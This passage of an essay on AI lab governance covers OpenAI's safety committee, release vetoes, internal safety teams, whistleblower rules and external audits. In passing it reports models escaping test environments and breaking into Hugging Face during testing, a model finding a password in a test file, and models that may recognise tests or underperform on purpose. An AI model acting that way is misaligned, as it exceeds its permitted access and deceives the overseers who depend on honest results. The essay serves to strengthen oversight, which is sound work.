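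The foundation has money at stake too. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the commercial arm's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff, warns in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this could bias the committee towards speed. The group campaigned against the restructuring but called the final terms a substantial improvement on the original plan.

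#### What the attorneys general can monitor

California's attorney general can monitor later developments under an agreement with OpenAI. Senior people from the commercial arm must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must promptly hand over the contract containing the approval right and any important amendment to it. The foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, and at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up important rights over the commercial arm. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

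These rights protect the committee's existence more than they check its judgement. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to tell the attorney general before it releases a model. It lets the attorney general's office hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that need 21 days' notice. If the attorney general suspected that the committee had wrongly allowed a release, the state would have to find and pay for its own technical advice. The state could still act, because it enforces charity directors' duties, and Not For Private Gain argue that directors breach those duties if they fail, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release.

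#### The members

In November 2025, the committee's four members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive (Fortune, 2025). Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left.

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano, like Kolter, is a director of the foundation only and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. The state agreements required a second such director within a year, and his appointment met that deadline. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards, so under ordinary majority voting they could outvote Kolter and Christiano. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters for *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the deal envisions a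 "pretty active role" for the committee, but that much would depend on who its members were and their relationship to OpenAI.

Christiano is unlikely to be complacent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year and a 15% risk over the next three, but stressed that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply to a committee whose decisions rarely become public.

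### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the order of decisions. This version predates the restructuring, but Stokel-Walker described the same order in November 2026.

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the test results. It judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
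2. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

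The chief executive has a great deal of control over the first two steps. The framework defines OpenAI's leadership as the chief executive or a delegate. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final word within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't delay a release by refusing to finish its review. Only the committee and the board have any independence from the chief executive.

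The framework also doesn't yet reflect the state agreements. It lets the board reverse decisions, while the agreements let the committee itself halt a release. The agreements should prevail, but staff need a single procedure to follow when a launch is hours away. OpenAI was already preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its training practices as still in progress. A new version could state in one sentence whether a release has to wait for the committee.

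### Is the committee's power an approval right or a veto?

California's memorandum describes an "effective" approval right, which could mean either a right that works in practice or an arrangement with a similar effect to approval. The memorandum also ties the right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, which the company had described as authority to delay a release. Such authority is a veto, meaning a power to delay, halt or reverse something that would otherwise go ahead.

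The best evidence that the committee has an approval right is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter mentioned a "final review" by the committee and said its requests for more data beforehand had sometimes delayed models. If every major release waits for that review, the committee has something close to an approval right in practice.

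On the public evidence, the committee has a veto and usually reviews major releases in advance. It isn't clear what counts as a major release, or what OpenAI would do if the committee couldn't meet. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has "final authority" over releases. That is accurate for decisions to block a release, but under the framework the chief executive makes the decision to go ahead.

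The committee has used its power at least a little. Kolter testified that it had "sort of formally requested a delay" on two occasions and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence because Kolter was under oath, but Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee requested the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A better test of its power would be a release that the chief executive wanted and the committee stopped, but no such case is public.

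A chief executive can also withhold a model, so a withheld model doesn't prove that the committee acted. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI decided in late September 2026 not to release its next Astra model after finding that it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

### What critics and OpenAI say about the committee

In their September 2026 assessment of OpenAI's commitments, Not For Private Gain counted the power to halt releases as honoured, because of Kolter's testimony, and presumed the approval right had been honoured too. They judged OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three other commitments: to consider only the mission in safety decisions, to give the foundation enough staff and resources, and to have a majority of independent directors on the commercial board.

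The most serious complaint is about staff. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial arm "ensures safety". That description doesn't fit well with the committee's power to overrule the commercial arm on safety.

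Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee knew that OpenAI's models had already escaped their test environments before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in happened during testing, so the committee had no release to halt. Its authority also covers model development, but it can only require changes to experiments it knows about.

Not For Private Gain's last main criticism is that the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, is a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so breaking the stricter promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework may carry no such penalty.

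OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security across all of OpenAI, and the company said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

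Christiano's appointment addressed another complaint in Not For Private Gain, that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. It did much less to address the shortage of staff. The wider the committee's remit, the less plausible it is that five part-time members can cover it alone. OpenAI could answer many of the remaining doubts by publishing the contract, the September 2024 resolution that set out the committee's authority, and a short account of each delay.

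### When staff and investors refuse to accept a decision

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used the strongest power in the table and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they could not keep him out. Their only explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

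Over the next few days, the investors and employees the company depended on made the decision unworkable. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the directors. Altman soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

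A review by the law firm WilmerHale traced Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Staff might react differently to a board that stopped a dangerous model and could explain why. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert witness said that a board could not accept such conduct if the allegation were true, according to Piedmont Exedra.

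A body's power to demand changes can depend on stronger powers. If a chief executive ignores the demand, the body needs to be able to halt the release. If the chief executive ignores the halt, someone has to go to court or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's committee can't dismiss Altman itself. The foundation's board would have to enforce the contract, or replace the commercial arm's directors until a majority was willing to act. Other shareholders can push back, because a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove commercial directors, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. Anthropic's trust also has to work mainly through the directors it elects.

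A halt should be easier to defend than a dismissal, since employees keep their leader and the company may lose only a few weeks. A committee can make a halt more likely to be accepted by publishing its powers long before it uses them, so that staff and investors know about them before they join or invest. It should also write down its reasons before it announces a halt and be ready to explain them to employees that day. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, it gave staff one vague sentence of explanation and left others to explain the rest.

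### The power of refusal in medical research

Review boards in American medical research have a much older approval right, backed by law. Under federal regulations known as the Common Rule, a board must approve most government-funded research on people before it begins. Officials at the university or hospital may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not overrule a rejection.

Under the same rule, an AI developer's chief executive could cancel a release that the safety committee had approved, but could not go ahead with one that the committee had refused or never considered. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the chief executive decides first, and the committee or board steps in if it disagrees.

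Some of the procedures are worth copying too. A medical board that refuses a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. For certain low-risk studies, the chair or one experienced member can approve the work alone, but only the full board can refuse it. The board can also suspend an approved study that causes unexpected serious harm. A developer could similarly let one committee member approve a minor update within a day but require a full vote for a major model.

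The government enforces the rule. After Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. No AI developer faces a comparable penalty for bypassing its own committee.

However, requiring a body's approval ensures only that someone reviews a proposal, not that they review it carefully. A review board at Johns Hopkins had approved the asthma study. In 2009, congressional investigators sent three boards a proposal to test a fictitious surgical gel on patients. Two boards rejected it, and the third, a commercial board that charged for its reviews, approved it.

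### Does a power to halt do more harm than good?

Delays can be harmful too. In the mid-2000s, intensive care units in Michigan sharply reduced deadly bloodstream infections by having staff follow a simple checklist. Federal officials then objected that the project had not gone through the proper ethics review, and its researchers had to stop collecting data until the officials changed their minds in 2008. An AI committee could make the same kind of mistake by delaying a model that helps doctors, or one that finds security flaws before criminals do.

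Committee members may also lean towards caution because they would be blamed for approving a model that caused a disaster, while few people would notice the patients whom a delayed model would have helped. Economists have long made this complaint about drug regulators. It applies less to a company's own committee, whose members hear constantly from colleagues who want to launch. At OpenAI, the foundation also benefits from the company's growth through its shares and warrant.

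If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, holding back may cost a company money without making anyone much safer. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its required safeguards after such a release if it rigorously confirms the facts and judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the updated framework.

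These are sensible conditions, but executives would be judging whether they were met just when they most wanted to launch. A committee that can halt a release even when the thresholds allow it can check whether the rival's model is as dangerous as management believes. Competition is therefore a good reason to give the committee evidence about rivals, but it does little to justify denying it the power to halt.

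Short delays probably do a developer little competitive harm. If major releases are about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimated, a two-week delay is about an eighth of the interval. OpenAI's committee formally asked for two delays in its first 20 months as an independent body, and OpenAI remained one of the leading developers. A six-month halt would do much more harm, and a company acting alone might lose customers and researchers to less careful rivals. Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, although developers can do a lot by themselves, including slowing down when necessary.

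A company can make an approval right less burdensome by limiting it to models that reach a high risk threshold or are much more capable than earlier ones. It can give the committee ten working days to decide after receiving a complete file, and require the committee to specify what evidence would change its mind if it refuses approval. A halt could expire after 30 days unless the committee renews it with new reasons. If the committee misses its deadline, the decision should pass to substitute members or to the independent directors, and the release should stay on hold until they decide.

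## Setting up the internal safety team and its reports to the board

A board committee will learn most of what it knows about the company's models from the internal safety team, the employees who check that safety controls work and that someone fixes the ones that don't. The head of the team therefore needs to be able to report bad news to the committee without the chief executive's permission. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to form such teams by 31 December 2026, but a team could exist by then and still lack access to the records it needs.

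### What the team does

The team should not build safeguards, because it would then be judging its own work. Building them is a job for the first of the three lines, which includes the researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests and the engineers who secure its test environments. Some of these people will later move to the safety team and bring useful knowledge. Gomez and colleagues warn that they need a cooling-off period before they check controls they recently helped to design. The IIA's standards for internal auditors set this period at 12 months.

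Most of the team's work follows the same five steps. For example, a developer might test its models' hacking skills in an environment that is supposed to have no internet connection.

1. The team lists this control, the risk it addresses, the engineer responsible for it and the evidence that would show it works.
2. A team member tests the control by trying to reach an outside server from inside the environment.
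3. The attempt succeeds, through a service that downloads software updates. The team records the failure, even if an engineer closes the gap that afternoon.
4. The team and the engineer's manager agree on a permanent fix, a date, and a named person to make it.
5. After that date, the team repeats the test and tries similar routes. It closes the entry only if every attempt fails.

People easily skip the last step because they believe the work is done. In March 2017, security staff at the credit bureau Equifax told colleagues to fix a serious software flaw within 48 hours. Nobody fixed one of the affected systems, a scan failed to detect this, and hackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. Gomez and colleagues point out that Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents.

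A new team can't test everything at once. Gomez and colleagues distinguish checks on the model, on the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and on how the company makes decisions. Checks on the model reveal the most about its dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Checks on decision-making cost little and stay valid for longer, but a company with excellent written procedures can still have filters that fail.

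A small team should probably start with the systems around the model, because ordinary computer security auditors already know how to test them, and bring in outside specialists to test the model itself. It can take its first list of controls from the company's published safety framework.

Annual checks, which are standard for high-risk areas in other industries, are too slow for much of this work. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues suggest extra checks after a safety incident, or when a model improves unexpectedly or crosses a risk threshold. Even the quick reviews they describe take six to eight weeks, about half the time they estimate between major releases. The team therefore also needs automated tests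 that run every day, such as a program that keeps trying to connect to the internet from the test environment.

### Why the company also needs internal audit

A team that arranges fixes for safety problems can't give the board independent assurance about those fixes. Schuett argues that frontier developers also need an internal audit team, the third line in the three lines of defense model. The head of internal audit tells directors how far they can trust what the chief risk officer reports to them about the size of the risks.

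Suppose the safety team reports that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Internal auditors would ask who chose the tests, whether the testers also developed the model, and how well laboratory results predict what real users could do. They could also sit in on meetings and interview staff to check whether the company follows its safety framework in earnest or just ticks boxes. Schuett thinks box-ticking is a real danger because a pause would be expensive.

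Schuett acknowledges several problems with this proposal. Audits annoy busy people and can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before launch, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Managers can win the auditors over. Few people know both AI and auditing, so a developer would have to train auditors in AI, AI specialists in auditing, or some of each.

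Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. No frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote, so there was no evidence from AI developers.

Many listed companies already have internal auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires them, though Nasdaq does not. These auditors traditionally concentrate on finance, so a developer may need to widen their role and hire people who understand AI models. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. A young company could copy Monzo, a British online bank, which outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

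A company too small for a separate audit function should at least have one person arrange each repair and another confirm it. It should also have an outsider check the safety team's work once a year.

### Who the head reports to

The head of the safety team should report to the chief executive on everyday matters, such as office space and expenses, and to the chair of the board's safety committee on the team's findings. The chair should also approve the team's plan and budget. The committee and the chief executive should get each report at the same time. Executives may attach a reply, but they should not be able to edit the report or hold it back.

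The independent directors should hire the team's head, set the head's pay and decide on any dismissal, as they would for a safety officer. The charter should define dismissal to include a demotion, a large budget cut or a transfer of the team to another department.

The head also needs the right to meet the directors without executives present. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet internal auditors periodically without management. A safety committee should set aside time to see the head privately at every meeting, perhaps the last half hour. If private meetings happen only on request, the chief executive will take a request as a sign that something is wrong, and a cautious head may wait too long to ask. The committee should also occasionally meet the testers without the head, who may have grown too close to management.

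A drawback of this independence is that engineers who expect every mistake to reach the board may stop telling the safety team about their mistakes. The team can reduce this problem by giving engineers two working days to correct factual errors in its findings before it sends them to the board. But the team should make the final decision on how serious a finding is.

### A report that directors can use

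A committee of part-time directors needs a monthly report of four or five pages, because it will not read 100 pages of test results. Using the same headings each time makes omissions easy to notice. The examples in this table are invented.

| Heading | What directors need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds approached | Latest score, the threshold, and how much higher the score might go with more effort | The model scored 41 on the hacking test, and the threshold is 50. Testers had six days and think two more weeks could add 5 to 10 points. |
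| Tests skipped or shortened | Which tests, who decided and why | The head of research cut the sabotage test from ten days to four to keep the launch date. |
| Incidents and near misses | What happened, what stopped it and whether it could happen again | A model found a working password in a test file. It did not use the password, but no control would have prevented it. |
| Overdue fixes | Original date, current date, number of extensions and person responsible | A fix due on 1 March now has a date of 1 June, after three extensions. |
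| Dissenting views | The objection in the employee's own words, and management's reply | Two testers think the filter is too weak for a public release. The product team disagrees. |

The first example shows why directors need the testers' estimate as well as the score. At 41 out of 50, the model looks comfortably safe, but the testers' estimate would put it at 46 to 51. Directors who saw only the score would probably move on to the next item instead of asking for the extra two weeks.

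Near misses belong in the report because they often show how a later accident will happen. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The Hugging Face break-in followed weeks later. Each sign may have looked minor to the person who saw it, but a committee would have found it harder to dismiss a list of several in one month. Nobody can know whether OpenAI's committee would have acted on such a list.

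The report needs to show the original due date for each overdue fix. If it shows only the newest date, a manager can postpone a repair three times and never appear late. When an entry has nothing to report, the team should explain how it checked. "No near misses" is reassuring if the team searched the logs of 400 test runs, but means almost nothing if it waited for people to come forward.

Company lawyers may object to putting all this in writing, since anyone who sues after an accident could use it as evidence. They have reason to worry: Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. But a committee can't act on risks it never hears about, and Delaware's courts have been hardest on boards whose minutes showed no discussion of safety. The lawyers can check the report's wording, but they should not be able to remove an entry.

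### Why directors need a second source

Even an honest team will miss things, and a committee that relies on the team alone will miss them too. Suppose a developer has four layers of protection: its controls, the internal safety team, an external auditor and the board committee. Each layer misses 20% of serious problems, and whether one layer misses a problem has no bearing on whether the others do. The share of problems that passes all four is

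0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

Now suppose the auditor and the committee see only what the internal team reports, so that they miss whatever it misses. A problem then has to get past only the controls and the team:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

Out of 10,000 serious problems, 400 would get through instead of 16, or 25 times as many, although the company has the same four layers on its organisation chart.

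Giving only the auditor its own access to logs and staff recovers much of the loss. If the committee still relies on what the team and the auditor tell it, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of problems get through. The committee can reduce this share further with its own source of information, such as private conversations with employees.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many problems each layer misses at a real developer. The layers will miss some of the same problems even if each has its own access, for instance because everyone relies on the same tests. The calculation also assumes that the company deals with a problem as soon as any layer finds it. That assumption did not hold at OpenAI, according to an account of what happened before the Hugging Face break-in.

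### The warnings at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story.

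The evidence for the warnings is good, because the reporters saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed is somewhat weaker, since it comes from employees who spoke anonymously. Executives at a large developer receive many warnings, and most are not followed by a disaster, so they could reasonably decide that a particular worry did not justify a delay. The emails don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

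But the executives' reply addressed the schedule, not the monitoring the employees had asked about. The executives were also responsible for releasing the models on time, which is the conflict of interest that a separate reporting line is meant to avoid. With a better system, the safety team would have logged the emails as a dissenting view, tested the monitoring and sent the result to the committee along with the executives' reply. The directors would then have made the decision, though they might still have let the tests go ahead.

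### Channels for employees who disagree

Some employees won't trust the safety team, or will want to complain about it. Schuett suggests that they could go to internal audit, because it is independent of management but can keep sensitive details inside the company. In a company without internal auditors, they could contact the committee's chair directly.

California's SB 53 requires part of this (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A large frontier developer must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously. Each month, it must update the person who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

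SB 53 also forbids frontier developers of any size to retaliate against these employees for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague covered by the law who has authority to investigate. An employee who sues must show that retaliation for a protected report probably contributed to the company's action, such as a dismissal. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can also issue a temporary order before the case is over, and must consider whether the company's conduct would make other employees afraid to report dangers.

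Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. But the protection is narrow in several ways:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who stumbles on a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
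- The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A report that the company has broken SB 53 also counts. A general worry about weak monitoring, like the one in the OpenAI emails, might not.
- Few companies clearly had to provide the anonymous channel at first. OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer in January 2026, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

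A developer can fix most of this in its own rules by opening the channel to all staff and contractors and accepting any safety concern raised in good faith. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because if only three people worked on a test, their manager can guess who complained about it. Reports should therefore go to someone outside their department, who can remove identifying details before passing them on.

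SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, even though an evaluator may be the only outsider with no stake in the launch and enough access to understand a warning. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind used an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to ask companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. A dispute at OpenAI two years later showed what can go wrong when staff and management disagree about contact with such an organisation.

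### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

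*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers disagreed with OpenAI in a letter to its safety oversight groups. Korbak said that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had given him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

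The public can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid. A developer has good reasons to protect some information, such as a method for getting past its safeguards, even from a trusted evaluator.

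Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking openly to evaluators. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had described their departure had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who reads that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with METR, without learning what they did wrong, will find it safest to tell METR as little as possible. The employee could not rely on SB 53, which does not protect disclosures to an evaluator.

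Developers can prevent much of this uncertainty by agreeing on the rules before an evaluator starts work. They should name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and list the few kinds of information that those employees need permission to share. Someone should answer requests for permission within a day, and the committee should settle disagreements. Employees should also be free to tell the evaluator that the company has withheld something, even if they may not say what it is.

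The committee should review any proposed dismissal of a safety employee before it takes effect. If the company suspects a leak, it can cut off the employee's access to its systems immediately and keep paying them while the committee investigates. The committee should hear from the employee directly and use a lawyer who doesn't also work for management. It should then tell the rest of the staff which rule the employee broke, in enough detail that they know what they are still allowed to say.

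## Hiring an outside auditor

An external auditor can tell the board committee whether the safety team's reports are accurate, as long as it can examine the company's models and records itself. The committee should choose the auditor, fix the fee in advance and receive the full report. It also has to decide what it wants to find out, because organisations offer at least three different services that they call an AI audit.

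### Three services under one name

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a hacking test for every new model, and stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more. An outside organisation could check this in three ways.

- **Testing the model:** an evaluator runs its own hacking tests and tries to get past the safeguards.
- **Auditing compliance:** an auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised, on the version it released, and whether the right people approved the result.
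- **Judging the framework:** a reviewer asks whether 50 is a safe threshold, and whether the framework leaves out serious risks such as theft of the model.

A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. It might follow every rule in a framework whose thresholds are far too high, or release a fairly safe model after skipping half its tests.

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), combines all three. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, led the work. Some co-authors work for organisations that test models and would gain from more demand for audits.

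The White House accord covers less. It calls for an auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls are working. That clearly includes testing safeguards such as filters and monitoring, but it includes checking compliance with the safety framework only if the company counts its procedures as controls. The wording doesn't call for the auditor or evaluator to judge whether the framework is good enough.

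The timetable is also a problem, because the companies promised to hire their auditors a month before they have to set minimum standards for their controls. An auditor could therefore sign a contract before knowing what standards it will measure the company against, and the company will write those standards. A contract signed in December should let the auditor renegotiate the scope in February and criticise the standards.

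The audit should also cover more than the company's best-known model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. The public version of a model may have good safeguards while the version staff use has fewer. The company may loosen a filter the week after the test, or protect its public service well but leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. The auditor needs a list of every model the company runs, including those only employees use, and should report which ones it did not examine.

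### Who hires and pays the auditor

Financial auditing had a similar conflict of interest before Enron's collapse. In one year, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it objected to Enron's accounts, and some of its consultants had helped design the systems its auditors examined.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's audit committee, rather than management, now appoints the financial auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. Audit firms may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

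An AI developer can copy these rules into the charter of its safety committee. The committee should interview candidates without executives present and sign the contract itself. It should reject any firm that helped design the controls it would audit, a conflict of interest that Desai also warns about. Management can still negotiate practical matters such as security passes.

Under these rules the company still pays its auditor, so an auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a board to inspect audit firms, and in 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but this is still a poor result for a profession with licences, detailed standards and more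 than a century of practice.

Some of the best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories cut pollution.

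The experiment changed several things at once, so payment may not explain the whole result. It's also much easier to remeasure the smoke from a chimney than to recheck a judgement about an AI model. But the result is strong enough that frontier developers should try something similar. The accord's six signatories could pay into a common fund and let an outside organisation assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by regulators and by insurers, who lose money if an audit misses a serious risk. They do not recommend one payment arrangement, because there is little evidence on any of them, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

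A company acting alone can hire its auditor for one non-renewable term of perhaps three years. It can also copy a rule for listed American companies, which must announce a change of financial auditor and describe any recent disagreements with the old one. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with that account.

The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder for an auditor to stay independent. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories and earned the same amount from each would get about 17% of its income from each one. It could get below these limits by taking other work, such as testing AI products for hospitals, but the specialists best able to audit frontier models may have few other customers.

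### What the auditor may see

Most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer does. Such testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it provides weak evidence that a model is safe and reveals almost nothing about the company.

| Access | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|
| The model without its safeguards | What a thief, or a user who gets past the filters, could do with it |
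| The model's internal workings and written reasoning | Whether it recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them |
| Training and testing records | Whether the company trained the model on the test questions or left out bad results |
| Decision records and internal messages | Who objected to a release, and what management did about it |
| Private interviews with staff | Whether people follow the written procedures |

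Companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders all this. A leak could help a rival copy the model or a criminal get past its safeguards, and privacy and export laws limit who may see some of the material. Companies already deal with similar risks when they let a potential buyer inspect their business. They can let a few named auditors read the most sensitive files on company computers at company premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

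The contract should also protect the auditor by forbidding the company to view, keep or train on the test questions without permission. Otherwise, the company could train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise this. They also report that some companies limit how many questions an evaluator can send, or change the model during a test without saying so, which can make the earlier results useless.

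If the company refuses access, the auditor should state in the report what the company withheld. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. A safety auditor who asked for the training records and never received them should not write that the audit found no problems with training.

### How long the audit takes

Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and sometimes get only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes many months. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so an auditor could start in January and still be negotiating access in the summer, after the company has released two more models.

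The contract should set a date for the first report, perhaps four months after signing, and give the company three working days to answer each request for documents. If the company misses a deadline, the auditor should tell the committee that week. The report should note any delays still unresolved when the audit ends.

An auditor's conclusions go out of date as quickly as the safety team's own checks, so the auditor's report should list the exact versions it covers and the changes that would invalidate its conclusions.

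### The report and what happens in a dispute

Like the safety team's reports, the full audit report should go to the board committee and the chief executive together. Brundage and colleagues would also give it to regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair, because a company that writes its own summary can leave out the worst finding without printing anything false.

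At a minimum, the summary should name the auditor and state what it examined, what it left out, how much access it had and what it concluded. Financial auditors promise only reasonable confidence that the accounts contain no major errors, but many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. People are likely to misunderstand AI audits in the same way. A customer who reads that a model "passed an independent audit" may not realise that the auditor spent three weeks testing it for one kind of danger.

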